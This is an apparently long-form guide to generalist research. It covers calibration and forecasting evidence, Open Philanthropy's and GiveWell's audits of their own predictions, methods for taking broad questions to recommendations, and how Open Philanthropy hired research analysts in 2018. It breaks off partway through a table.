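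Making short-term forecasts on real questions is slower but closer to the job, because the researcher has to find and weigh evidence. The questions can be about elections, company announcements or the organisation's own work, as long as most resolve within a few months. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a staff tournament with questions on Olympic wins, celebrity couples and GiveWell's own figures.

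The third part of the routine is to log predictions in research reports. In its template for grant write-ups, Open Philanthropy suggests that investigators scan their draft for expectations or worries they could turn into predictions. Each entry has a probability, an outcome, a date, and space to score it later as true, false or not assessed. An analyst writing about a restaurant chain's promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens might log: "70%: the chain's report for 2027 will show that at least 90% of its eggs were cage-free."

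Wording a forecast so that it can be scored takes more care than beginners expect. Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) includes a forecast from 1964 that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which nobody can score without deciding what counts as reliable. Even a precise forecast sometimes can't be scored. GiveWell gave a 60% chance that its estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023, but by then it didn't have enough new data to update the estimate.

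Every six months or so, the researcher sorts the resolved claims into confidence bands and compares her average confidence in each band with the share of claims that came true. It helps if a colleague does the scoring. Trivia results should stay separate from the rest, since good calibration on geography could hide overconfidence about grants.

### How many claims a review needs

A perfectly calibrated person who makes ten claims at 80% confidence will get six or fewer right about one time in eight, so a score of six is only weak evidence of overconfidence. The table shows approximately how many claims at 80% confidence are needed to detect gaps of different sizes between confidence and accuracy. The middle column gives the number at which a gap of that size would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. A researcher who is overconfident by that amount could still have a lucky run, so the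 last column gives the number needed for a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

| Overconfidence | Claims before the gap means much | Claims for a good chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points (60% come true) | 15 | 35 |
| 10 points (70% come true) | 60 | 140 |
| 5 points (75% come true) | 250 | 530 |

Few researchers will collect sixty predictions in one confidence band from their own reports. A grant write-up at Open Philanthropy contained roughly three to eight predictions. An analyst who writes ten reports a year with five predictions in each will make fifty, or about five in each of ten confidence bands, so she would need about twelve years to reach sixty in one band. She can use two or three wide bands instead, or combine her record with her team's. These numbers hold only if the predictions are independent. Five predictions about one charity may all fail because its director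 resigned, in which case they count as little more than one.

### Trials of calibration training

The best evidence that training helps comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the team randomly assigned volunteers to a short online course or an untrained control group. Each year the volunteers could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date, and could update their forecasts until each question closed.

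The course took about an hour at most. It taught people to start from the base rate among similar past cases, average independent estimates, revise their beliefs in proportion to new evidence, and watch for common biases. In the first year, a second group learned to work through best-case and worst-case scenarios instead, and the results were almost the same.

| Tournament | Trained forecasters | Control group | Improvement in Brier score |
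|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12, probability course | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 2011–12, scenario course | 113 | 152 | 11% |
| 2012–13 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

Untrained forecasters in the first year averaged about 0.21 on the scale used here, so a 10% improvement is about 0.02. Removing 14 points of overconfidence from every forecast would have the same effect. That is a large improvement for an hour's training, and the advantage lasted through each nine-month tournament.

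The later tournaments partly replicate the first, since they used new questions and brought in new people. But returning forecasters stayed in their original groups, and the same team designed the course, ran the trials and was trying to win the competition. Chang and colleagues also counted only people who had attempted more than 30 questions in the year. If training affected who reached that threshold, the trained and untrained groups were no longer strictly comparable. The volunteers were also unusually keen, spending around four hours a week on forecasting, and two-thirds reported some graduate education. An independent trial that measured the quality of research staff's reports as well as their forecasts would be more useful to an employer.

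The trials offer some guidance on what to teach. In the final year, forecasts that people explained with a comparison class were more accurate than others, while a module on political science was not associated with any improvement. This is a correlation, and better forecasters may have used comparison classes more often. Taking part in an earlier tournament made no significant difference on its own. In the first year, trained people also made more forecasts per question, which accounted for part of their advantage. A course may therefore help partly by getting people to revise their answers.

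### Open Philanthropy's audit of its own predictions

Open Philanthropy began experimenting with recording numerical predictions in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. By March 2022 its staff had made 2,850, mostly about what grantees would achieve. For example, staff gave a 70% chance that a grantee would soon have staff in at least two more European countries, and an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. Of the 1,345 predictions ready for scoring, staff had marked 743 as true or false.

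| Stated confidence | True | Total | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5 | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 10 | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 20 | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 24 | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 69 | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 64 | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 86 | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 65 | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 34 | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 5 | 8 | 63% |

Each band includes its upper limit, so a claim at exactly 80% belongs to the 70–80% band. Prieto judges the organisation reasonably well calibrated except above 90%. Eight claims is a small sample, but if someone's 95% claims were well calibrated, three or more out of eight would fail less than 1% of the time. Events in the two lowest bands also happened more often than staff expected, and those in the 70–80% band slightly less often. None of these smaller gaps is strong evidence on its own, and the gap in the 50–60% band is in the other direction, but together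 they suggest mild overconfidence.

The mean Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time. About half of the predictions came true, so the parts of the score are easy to separate:

- Uncertainty: 0.250
- Resolution: 0.037, out of a possible 0.250
- Miscalibration: 0.217 − 0.250 + 0.037 = 0.004

A miscalibration of 0.004 corresponds to a typical gap of about six percentage points between confidence and results. Staff had a fairly accurate sense of how much they knew, but their resolution was weak: they were not much better at telling which predictions would come true than if they had always given the base rate. Muehlhauser thought people could achieve good calibration through reflection and training, whereas resolution requires gathering evidence on the particular question. Staff had made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes, and Prieto wasn't sure that spending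 longer would be worthwhile, given investigators' other duties.

Investigators usually scored their own predictions, and could have chosen easy events or scored themselves too generously without realising it. A further 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, many because the grant was still active and might be renewed, and these may not resemble the scored ones. Staff also reviewed 115 predictions but left them unscored, some because the wording was too vague and others because the grant was never made.

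GiveWell found a similar pattern in a smaller audit. Of 660 forecasts about grants made between 2021 and 2023, 198 had resolved. Events that staff considered unlikely happened somewhat more often than predicted, and events they considered likely happened somewhat less often. For example, forecasts in the 10–20% band averaged 17%, but 25% of those events happened. GiveWell also noticed that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. This is more useful to a manager than a general warning about overconfidence because she can correct for it in the next plan. Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, closed its fund for forecasting projects in March 2026, but its grantmakers still often make predictions about their own grants.

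### From short questions to long ones

An employer who trains or tests people with trivia and one-year forecasts assumes that the results carry over to questions about the next fifty years. There is much better evidence that they carry over from trivia to short-term forecasting than from short-term to long-term forecasting.

Accuracy on short-term forecasts is a fairly stable trait. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events and found that individual skill was surprisingly consistent over two years. Cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted that skill. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, consider past forecasting accuracy a better predictor than any of the others they list. Calibration is one of those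 others, which supports some use of trivia questions.

A short test may identify accurate forecasters nearly as well as a long track record does. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a preprint from a group led by Himmelstein, describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy on a wide range of events. A newsletter article on the work, *the forecasting proficiency test*, gives a figure of more than 60%. The test includes real forecasting questions, so it measures much more than trivia would. It also misses some good forecasters. A third of the superforecasters, who had earned that label through high accuracy in earlier tournaments, scored no higher than the 75th percentile.

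Open Philanthropy's audit is a reason not to expect too much from trivia practice alone. Many staff there had done several hours of calibration training, and their predictions showed decent calibration but weak resolution. The audit had no untrained group for comparison, but the result is what we would expect if practice mainly taught people how much they knew.

The case for the second step is that some of the same habits should help at any distance. Starting from a base rate and admitting ignorance are sensible whether a question resolves next spring or in 2050, and a person who is wildly overconfident about next year probably won't be reliable about the next century. There is also some direct evidence that long-range forecasting is possible. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) revisits forecasts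 made in 1988 and 1997, some of them for 25 years ahead, about which countries would declare nuclear weapons and which borders would change.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* scores the forecasters by the chance that they gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. On nuclear weapons over 25 years, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. On border changes, every score was at least 0.75. These scores are high, but they measure only ranking, and someone can rank events correctly while giving all of them probabilities that are far too high. The questions may also have been easy, and Tetlock and colleagues admit that Pakistan was obviously a greater proliferation risk than Ireland. They also acknowledge that the samples were small, the probability scale was flawed and forecasters had little time to think. The results are for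 groups, so an employer can't tell from them whether the people who did best over one year also did best over 25.

One reason to doubt that calibration on short-range questions transfers to long-range ones is that long-range questions require extra skills. If an event has an annual risk of f and each year is independent, the risk of it happening at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. A constant 1% annual risk of nuclear war would give a risk of about 63% over a century. A forecaster who is perfectly calibrated on one-year questions could still get 1% by averaging the annual risks, or 100% by adding them.

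Slow feedback also makes long-range forecasting difficult. Muehlhauser notes that most Good Judgment Project forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. At that distance a forecaster can learn from her errors, and the world usually hasn't changed much. Over decades, the comparison classes that she used successfully may stop applying, and she won't find out in time to adjust. Open Philanthropy found that its longer forecasts were about as accurate as its shorter ones, but only 13% of them looked four or more years ahead, and staff had probably avoided long-range questions that seemed hopeless.

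The most direct data come from a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts estimated risks to humanity and answered shorter-term questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of 172 questions to resolve. Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with how large they thought the long-term risks were, so an employer couldn't use it to decide whether the optimists or the pessimists were right.

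The tournament doesn't show that skill fails to transfer, because nobody yet knows which long-term estimates were right. Most participants were also highly skilled, and a correlation is hard to find among people with similar scores. Many of the 38 questions rewarded expecting little change, since a simple rule predicting no change beat individual forecasters. That approach works poorly when change is rapid. For example, an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. When the next questions resolve in 2030, researchers will be able to compare accuracy over a few years with accuracy over eight.

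A calibration score is therefore more useful as a warning than as a qualification. An employer has good reason to worry about an analyst who is 20 points overconfident across a hundred resolved claims, whatever question she works on next. A good score gives much weaker grounds for trusting an analyst's estimate of a risk in 2100, and some conclusions can never be tested. In the work on caged hens, an analyst can predict whether the restaurant chain will keep its promise and learn the answer within two years, but a reviewer has to judge her view of how a hen's suffering compares with a person's by her argument alone.

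## Taking a broad question to a recommendation

When nobody can check a conclusion for decades, readers can only judge how the researcher reached it. Generalist researchers have no standard method like those chemists and economists learn at university. Most of the published advice comes from people who did this work for years at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and wrote down what had helped them. Nobody seems to have tested their methods against others.

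The researcher starts by identifying the decision that the question is meant to inform. They then split the question into parts, look briefly at each, choose which to study in depth, check the key sources, make an estimate, write it up and invite criticism. Most projects go through these steps more than once.

### Finding the decision

A researcher could spend a whole career on "How good are corporate campaigns for hens?" If the question is instead "Should we renew this $2 million grant or spend the money on fish welfare?", there are two possible answers, and she can stop when more work is unlikely to change which one she gives. *Tips for conducting worldview investigations*, a guide to research on very broad questions, recommends attacking the "action-relevant question" directly. But the funder may have overlooked the best option, and a researcher who only compares hens with fish won't find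 it, so it is worth spending a day at the start looking for other uses for the money.

The exact wording of the question matters too. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) asks how much computing power would be enough to perform any task the human brain can perform, which may be more than the minimum needed. Similarly, counting the bricks in an existing bridge shows how many are enough to build one, but not how few would do. A reader who mistook Carlsmith's figure for a minimum would wrongly conclude that nothing smaller could work.

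Researchers often drift towards an easier question than the one the decision depends on. For example, they can easily count the companies that have pledged to go cage-free, but a funder needs to know what its money changed.

### Splitting the question and making a quick pass

For a restaurant chain's pledge on cage-free eggs, a first split might be:

benefit per dollar = (hens covered × share of the pledge kept × share due to the campaign × improvement per hen) ÷ cost

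A split is good enough if the researcher could make her recommendation once she had every number on the right. A finer split exposes more assumptions, but each new part needs its own evidence. Parts can also overlap. If she leaves out hens whose owners would have switched anyway, then multiplies by the share due to the campaign, she makes the same deduction twice.

The opposite danger is that the division leaves a part out. Carlsmith divided the brain's signalling into standard signals between neurons, learning, and all other mechanisms, "known and unknown". Because he included the third category, he had to ask whether something outside the textbook picture could change the total. He also checked the division with people who knew more than he did. Adam Marblestone found it reasonable and close to his own, according to Open Philanthropy's published notes, *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*.

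The researcher then spends an hour or a day on each part and writes down a guess. Karnofsky, in *Learning By Writing*, goes further, recommending that people write down an answer to the whole question long before they are qualified to have an opinion. He reads one to three of the most prominent pieces for the claim, against it or reviewing both sides. Then he states his view boldly, lists the best counterarguments and tries to rebut them, which "generally fails almost immediately". He uses the points where it fails to decide what to read next. He revises his view or switches sides, and repeats this until he can no longer easily find faults.

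His example is the claim that human life has improved gradually and consistently. He read the relevant parts of two well-known books that defend it, along with their critics, and wrote that life had improved throughout history and that hunter-gatherers had been very violent. Writing this down helped him see that prehistory was the weakest part of his case, so studying any one of the many charts about recent centuries would be a poor use of time. He next tried arguing that hunter-gatherers had lived well, that farming had made life worse, and that humanity had been recovering ever since. He now thinks both versions were wrong.

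Karnofsky objects to reading both sides of everything before forming a view, because a question like "has life got better?" breaks down into a separate dispute for every measure of wellbeing in every period, and the reading would never end. He is probably right about very broad questions. But an early view could bias how the researcher interprets everything they read afterwards, and arguing the other side for a while may not fully correct for this. In his Open Philanthropy report on consciousness, Luke Muehlhauser warned that he had held its four main assumptions before he began and had come out more convinced of them, possibly because of confirmation bias.

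Sometimes the client wants only a quick review. Rethink Priorities' *Our research process* describes a ten-person global health team that had so far mostly written "shallow" reports for Open Philanthropy.

### Choosing where to dig

After the quick pass, the researcher has a list of uncertain guesses and time to investigate only a few. The value of investigating a guess depends on whether a better answer could change the decision, so the most uncertain guess isn't always the best choice.

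Suppose a funder must give its whole budget to one of two options. Option A yields 10 units of benefit per dollar. Option B yields either 25 or 0 with equal chance, so 12.5 on average. Without more research the funder should choose B. If it could learn B's true value first, it would do better:

- B yields 25 (half the time): choose B and get 25
- B yields 0 (half the time): choose A and get 10
- Expected result: 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 10 = 17.5

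The research is worth 17.5 − 12.5 = 5 units per dollar.

Now suppose that A is uncertain too and yields either 8 or 12. With B at 12.5, finding out which is worth nothing, because the funder would choose B either way. If A could instead yield 5 or 15, the funder would switch to A on learning that it yields 15 and stay with B otherwise, for an average of 13.75 and a gain of 1.25 from finding out.

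Research also uses money that could have gone to grants. With a budget of $1 million, learning about B is worthwhile if 17.5 × ($1 million − cost) is more than 12.5 × $1 million, so the research can cost up to about $286,000. With a budget of $10,000 the limit is about $2,900, so a small donor may do best to pick B without researching it further.

Real studies also give wrong answers. If a study of B is right 80% of the time, a positive result raises B's expected yield to 20, and a negative one lowers it to 5, so the funder switches to A. The overall expected yield is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15, which makes the study worth half as much as one that is always right. A study that is right 60% of the time or less is worth nothing here, because even a negative result wouldn't make A look better than B.

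Researchers are easily tempted to work on A because it may have a large literature and good data, while B has three studies and a lot of argument. The arithmetic is simple, and estimating the 25, the 0 and the odds of each is harder. But rough guesses are often enough to show that a sub-question can't affect the choice.

Researchers still need an answer to the questions they choose not to pursue. In *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, Karnofsky recalls asking colleagues at GiveWell whether they would rather spend another 100 hours on a problem or write a few sentences with their best guess and list it under "Questions for further investigation". One such problem was whether governments spend less on mosquito nets when charities pay for them. He recalls that GiveWell got to nearly all of these questions over the following years.

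### Checking the key sources

In *Minimal-trust investigations*, Karnofsky says that 99% of what he believes rests on trusting other people. He recommends occasionally suspending that trust and investigating one narrow question until one can keep up with the experts on it.

Karnofsky's main example is the case for insecticide-treated mosquito nets, which he helped investigate in GiveWell's early years. The short version of the case was already convincing, since randomised trials had shown that nets reduce malaria, and a Cochrane review estimated that they saved 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected. He read the whole review and many of the studies behind it, and found two differences between the trials and what charities were now doing.

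Some of the trials had sent people to homes daily or weekly to check that families were using the nets properly, which modern charities don't do. None of the trials had tested the long-lasting nets that charities now hand out. The last one had finished in 2001, and mosquitoes might have become resistant to the insecticide since then. So GiveWell had to find out how many people were using their nets, how common malaria still was and how far resistance had spread. Staff collected scattered survey data, read manufacturers' product descriptions and visited distributions. Karnofsky concluded that people were probably using the nets as intended 60–80% of the time, comparable to usage in the trials, and that resistance was a serious worry. He did most of this work by about 2012 and says his picture of nets is outdated.

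All this work left the original case mostly intact. A commenter on the forum version of *The Wicked Problem Experience*, another of Karnofsky's essays, objected that Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to pledge part of their income, had started recommending the same net charity after a much faster process. The commenter didn't fully endorse the objection, but it is fair, because a review by a reliable group and a few rules of thumb may be enough for a well-studied health programme. Karnofsky says that nets are among the cases where he learned least, and that most charitable programmes he examined this way left him with much more doubt. A researcher can't know in advance which kind of case she has, so she has good reason to read at least the one or two studies that her recommendation depends on.

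An easier check is to look up what a source actually claims. When one person criticises another for saying something, Karnofsky often finds the original passage, and he is surprised how often the critic has misrepresented it. Busy researchers tend to skip this check and cite a paper from its abstract or somebody else's summary.

### Making the estimate

Often nobody has measured the quantity the decision depends on. A *Fermi estimate* calculates it from rough figures for its parts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published a good example, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025). It estimates how many human workers OpenAI's computers could match, counting only tasks that AI systems can already do. The answer bears on how fast AI might speed up economic growth.

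They divided the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that OpenAI's models produce in a day by the number equivalent to one person's working day.

Denain and colleagues estimated the supply of tokens in two ways. They first calculated that OpenAI's chips for running models, equivalent to about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100s, would produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, they multiplied about 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for other customers, which gave 20 trillion. Their final median estimate was 19 trillion.

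It was harder to estimate how many tokens equal a working day. If people think at about 380 words a minute, eight hours is about 240,000 tokens. But GPT-5, OpenAI's model at the time, used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person about an hour, so matching eight hours of work would take 800,000 to 8 million. Combining the two approaches, Denain and colleagues estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

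Changing one input at a time while holding the other at its central value shows which contributes more to the spread. Dividing a supply of 19 trillion tokens by 7 million workers gives a central value of about 2.7 million tokens for one worker's working day.

| Input that varies | Range | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens produced per day | 10 trillion to 100 trillion | 3.7 million to 37 million |
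| Tokens per human working day | 240,000 to 8 million | 79 million down to 2.4 million |

Varying the supply of tokens changes the answer by a factor of 10, and varying the length of the working day changes it by a factor of 33. If the two are independent and their ranges represent the same level of confidence, the working day accounts for about 70% of the variance on a logarithmic scale. The published interval extends below every result in the table, so the full model must include more uncertainty than these ranges show.

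A researcher can use this to decide how to spend her next month. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* later put OpenAI's total computing power at 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with the 1.1 million that Denain and colleagues had assumed for that autumn. With everything else unchanged, the newer figure would raise the estimate from 7 million workers to about 11 million, which is a small change when the top of the interval is 750 times the bottom. Evidence on how many tokens it takes to do a day's work in law or accounting would help much more.

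The same test can be applied to Carlsmith's estimate. He multiplied 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections between neurons by 0.1 to 1 signals per second and by 1 to 100 calculations per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The last input accounts for two of the four powers of ten in that range. He also tried three other methods, including one that scaled up from the retina, because you can't find an error in the structure of a calculation from that calculation alone.

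A single number is easier to use in a budget than a range, but most readers will forget how uncertain it was. It is usually best to give both, and to name the input that matters most beside them. It also helps to recheck every figure after a revision. Denain and colleagues say that an older method's estimate of about 100,000 workers is around 500 times smaller than theirs, but their estimate is 7 million, which is 70 times as large. Their subtitle also has "tens of millions" of workers. Both discrepancies would fit an earlier draft with a median near 50 million, although the article doesn't mention one.

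### Writing it up

Muehlhauser's guide for Open Philanthropy, *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), starts from the reader's question: "How should I update my view in response to this?" Its main recommendations are to open with a summary that links to the supporting sections, to show which considerations matter most to the conclusion, and to say how confident the writer is in each major claim and what support the writer has for it.

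A researcher can express confidence with a word such as "plausible" or "likely", which is quick, or with a probability, which takes more thought but means the same thing to different readers. Muehlhauser saves probabilities for claims that matter. In a report on insomnia treatments, he wrote that he had found about 70 systematic reviews and thought the list was fairly complete. He added in a footnote that he was 70% confident he had missed fewer than five reviews of a specified kind, a claim that a critic could check.

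Muehlhauser lists more than a dozen kinds of support for a claim. An author may have examined a study carefully or only skimmed it, and may or may not feel qualified to judge it. Other claims rest on an expert's opinion, a simple argument or a vague impression from conversations. An author can name the kind of support in a few words, as Muehlhauser did when he wrote "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" about one way of measuring sleep.

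Here is an invented passage about the cage-free programme, as an analyst might first draft it:

> Corporate campaigns are highly effective. Research shows that most companies keep their cage-free pledges, and experts agree that campaigning was the main cause. The grant should be renewed.

And here it is after revision, with equally invented figures:

> We recommend renewing the grant, and are about 75% confident that this is better than funding the fish welfare proposal. The recommendation depends mostly on whether companies would have switched without the campaign. We think about a third would have, but this is a guess based on two conversations with campaigners, who have reasons to overrate their influence. If the true share is above two-thirds, we would fund the fish proposal instead. We are more confident (85%) that companies will keep most of their pledges, based on the public reports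 of the ten largest, which no outsider audits.

From the revised passage, the director can see that she would learn more from one phone call to an egg buyer than from another report on pledges. She can also disagree with the guess of one-third without rejecting the rest. But the revision makes the grant look less certain, and a busy director may prefer the first version.

Muehlhauser admits that his report on carbohydrates and obesity didn't make clear that randomised trials contributed most to his conclusion. Many authors attach the same cautious phrase to every sentence, which doesn't make weak evidence stronger and leaves the reader unable to tell a solid claim from a guess.

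Full transparency takes a lot of work. GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation had 125 endnotes, and Muehlhauser thinks this level of detail isn't worth the effort for most analysts. Open Philanthropy's *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* explains that near-complete disclosure suits GiveWell, which asks the public to follow its recommendations, but doesn't suit a grantmaker whose main job is to make good grants. When space is short, it is best used on the claims that would change the recommendation.

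### Inviting criticism

A researcher who shares a draft early can still change its direction, but her readers will spend time on faults she would have found herself. If she waits, she will get better criticism but may be too attached to the draft to accept it. *Tips for conducting worldview investigations* favours sharing "early, scrappy drafts". Karnofsky seeks comments once he can no longer easily find faults in a draft, first from people he knows and then from experts and the public. But he also tells researchers to check in constantly with a manager or colleague about where the argument is going. A researcher can reconcile this advice by showing a colleague the outline in the first week and showing outside experts the draft near the end.

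Honest comments are hard to get. Karnofsky, in *Beta Readers are Great*, points out that most people who aren't enjoying a piece just want to click away and won't explain why. Researchers without an employer have an even harder time. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, a review of careers in macrostrategy (the study of the biggest questions about humanity's future), warns that independent work usually lacks the feedback an institution provides.

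Authors who ask friends "what do you think?" invite a polite answer. It is more useful to ask a critic for the one assumption most likely to reverse the recommendation. Karnofsky also judges a report's rigour by how many hours a critic would need to show that its conclusion is significantly off or much less robust than claimed. He remembers GiveWell becoming much more successful with donors once it could answer their questions satisfactorily for an hour. He thinks that by then a clever outsider with no special knowledge would have needed at least ten hours to find a serious flaw.

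Criticism can continue after the decision. GiveWell compares the results of past grants with what it expected. It counts better results than expected as a mistake too, because it may have been giving that programme too little.

### When the question keeps changing

The steps are much harder to follow when the researcher doesn't yet know what she can argue. Karnofsky calls such tasks *wicked problems*, meaning that they are vaguely defined and there is no clear sign of when they are finished. In *The Wicked Problem Experience*, he reconstructs from memory an example from 2007, GiveWell's first year.

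After GiveWell had written to 107 charities and received 59 replies, Karnofsky set out to explain what its recommendations meant. He first wrote that GiveWell had looked for the charity that saves the most lives per dollar, but realised he couldn't defend this. His next version admitted that GiveWell had made some arbitrary choices and liked one applicant best, which was defensible but gave nobody a reason to read on. He then found a claim between the two, that the top charities were those with verifiable, demonstrated impact, ranked by estimated cost-effectiveness.

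To support it, he decided to check the websites of the 48 charities that hadn't replied and confirm that none had good evidence. He got through six in the first hour and expected the whole list to take eight. Then a water charity's site led him into the research on wells, and two weeks later he had checked only ten more. He gave himself one more week to finish, but reached only 60% of the list. In hindsight, he hadn't needed the claim and could have worded the page differently.

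His advice for such projects is mostly about noticing this sooner:

- Work from a complete outline of the argument, even if it is mostly guesses, and redo the outline as soon as part of it fails.
- Re-estimate the finishing date from the actual pace so far. At ten charities in two weeks, the remaining 32 would have taken more than six weeks.
- When a claim is too hard to defend, consider changing the claim before doing more research.
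- Write a short version of a difficult passage straight away, because a note saying "to do" hides how much work is left.
- Treat the first deadline as the date for setting a better one.

Karnofsky also advises against heroic efforts to catch up, and thinks that a few hours of solid work a day is often all one can manage early on. He wrote this for people who are already thorough and self-critical, and says he would emphasise very different things to an average person, since most people find it easy to skip steps. These habits may help someone finish a project without making its conclusions right. Karnofsky calls GiveWell's 2007 product "pretty bad", and none of its top charities were still on the list a few years later, when GiveWell began to direct large sums to charities.

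### What breadth consists of

A generalist researcher needs to know enough about a few general subjects to notice when something is wrong. Introductory university courses in statistics and microeconomics probably cover most of the formal part of that knowledge.

*Basic statistics* helps her judge how much a number could vary by chance and whether two pieces of evidence are independent. When the Against Malaria Foundation eventually supplied some data on malaria cases before and after it handed out nets, the figures were too noisy for GiveWell to conclude much from them. Someone without this training might have credited the nets with any fall in cases.

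Microeconomics helps researchers ask what would have happened otherwise. GiveWell worried that its top charity of 2007 was using subsidised prices to take customers from more expensive sellers, without increasing the number of people who owned the goods. If a charity spends $3 on each of 100 nets, and 70 of the buyers would have bought one from a shop anyway, it has spent $300 to put 30 extra nets into homes. Each extra net cost $10.

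*Reading studies critically* mostly means asking who took part, how the researchers measured the result and whether the setting resembles the one being researched. People who eat a lot of vegetables tend to have better lives in many ways, but Karnofsky now thinks this is because they also do many other things that people are supposed to do. Surveys of bed net use have a different weakness, since people may tell interviewers what they think the interviewers want to hear.

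*Knowing whom to ask* takes longest to learn. Carlsmith, who isn't a neuroscientist, consulted more than 30 experts for his report and noted where they disagreed or declined to form a view. To decide whom to trust on a subject, Karnofsky studies one small part of it in depth, looks for people who reason well about that part, and trusts them on the rest. He prefers people who are obsessed with the subject, check things themselves and take an interest in every school of thought. The method can go wrong, because a newcomer may misunderstand even the small part, and an excellent expert may never have studied that part. So Karnofsky looks for people who are thoughtful and responsive when discussing it, whether or not they agree with him.

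### How shallow breadth fails

A generalist's report can go wrong because its author missed a relevant literature. In his first attempt at the history of human wellbeing, Karnofsky noticed that all his charts came from books that might be biased, and that other charts might support the opposite conclusion. A reader of *Learning By Writing* suggested following citations backwards and forwards until the same pieces keep turning up. This works well within a discipline, but economists and epidemiologists may study the same programme under different names and rarely cite each other, so the search can end without finding the second group's work. Asking someone in a neighbouring field what they would read first takes ten minutes and may reveal a body of work that the search missed.

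*False precision* is harder to spot because a precise number looks carefully worked out. David Roodman, who reviewed prison studies for Open Philanthropy, also estimated the chance of a solar storm as large as the one in 1859. He later raised his best estimate from 0.33% to 0.70% per decade and widened his 95% confidence interval from 0–4.0% to 0–11.6%. The new estimate was well inside the old interval, so readers who had kept the interval in mind had little reason to be surprised. Anyone who had copied only "0.33%" into a spreadsheet would have had a figure that looked accurate to two digits but was less than half the revised estimate.

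The most serious failures come from building an estimate on one weak source, especially when it looks like several. While GiveWell was investigating mosquito nets, some people told its staff that there was proof beyond the trials, because malaria had also fallen everywhere that people had received nets. When GiveWell looked for the figures behind this claim, it found that in at least one case they were estimates from a model built on the assumption that places with more nets had less malaria, so they would have shown nets working even if the nets had stopped working.

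Asking how somebody had counted the cases exposed the problem. Reading more summaries wouldn't have, because even ten reports that repeated those figures would have added no evidence. A generalist can ask the same question about the two or three numbers a recommendation depends on, even in a field she has known for only a month.

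## Finding and selecting generalist researchers

Many employers of generalist researchers have applicants do a sample of the work before hiring them, because a résumé doesn't show whether someone would think to ask how the malaria cases in a report were counted. The best-documented example is Open Philanthropy's 2018 search for research analysts, which ran from February to December and ended with a three-month trial in which candidates evaluated the organisation's farm animal programme.

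### Open Philanthropy's 2018 round

Open Philanthropy advertised the posts on its website, on social media and on the 80,000 Hours podcast. It also emailed university departments and wrote to promising people individually. The process had four stages:

1. Staff screened résumés.
2. Applicants who passed took three work tests at home, for pay.
3. Staff interviewed the best of them, usually remotely.
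4. Twelve people came to work in person for three months, starting in September.

Open Philanthropy hired four people after the trial, and a fifth without a trial because their work tests were so good. People on the trial received a salary, health insurance and help with moving, and those who got no offer received three months' severance pay.

Muehlhauser, who led the search, reported that more than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed committed to the mission. But even after reviewing résumés, three tests and an interview, the hiring committee in most cases didn't have a good idea of who would suit the job until about two months into the work trial. He doubted that the committee could reduce this to less than four to six weeks for most late-stage candidates, even with better screening, partly because it was still finding out what a good analyst would produce.

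The trialists found the programme more stressful than staff had realised, partly because they didn't know how staff would judge their projects. Open Philanthropy decided against another trial of that size in 2019. Instead, it ran an unadvertised round and expected to try out far fewer people, tailoring each trial to the candidate.

Fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew. Muehlhauser took this as a sign that the demanding process might have driven away fewer good candidates than he had feared. But the percentage is of all applicants, including those who failed the résumé screen and never reached the tests. If 1,000 people had applied and 100 had reached the tests, nine withdrawals would be under 1% of applicants but 9% of those who reached the tests. The figure also leaves out anyone who stopped replying, or who read about a three-month trial and didn't apply.

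### Where the best applicants came from

Of the 58 people who did best on the work tests, 90% had heard about the jobs through several sources in Open Philanthropy's networks. None came through messages to strangers. Muehlhauser judged that 26% might not have applied without personal encouragement.

We can't tell whether outsiders are weaker candidates without knowing what share of *all* applicants came through the networks, which he doesn't give. The table shows two possibilities if 1,000 people had applied.

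| Source of applicants | Applied | Among the 58 best | Share who reached the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
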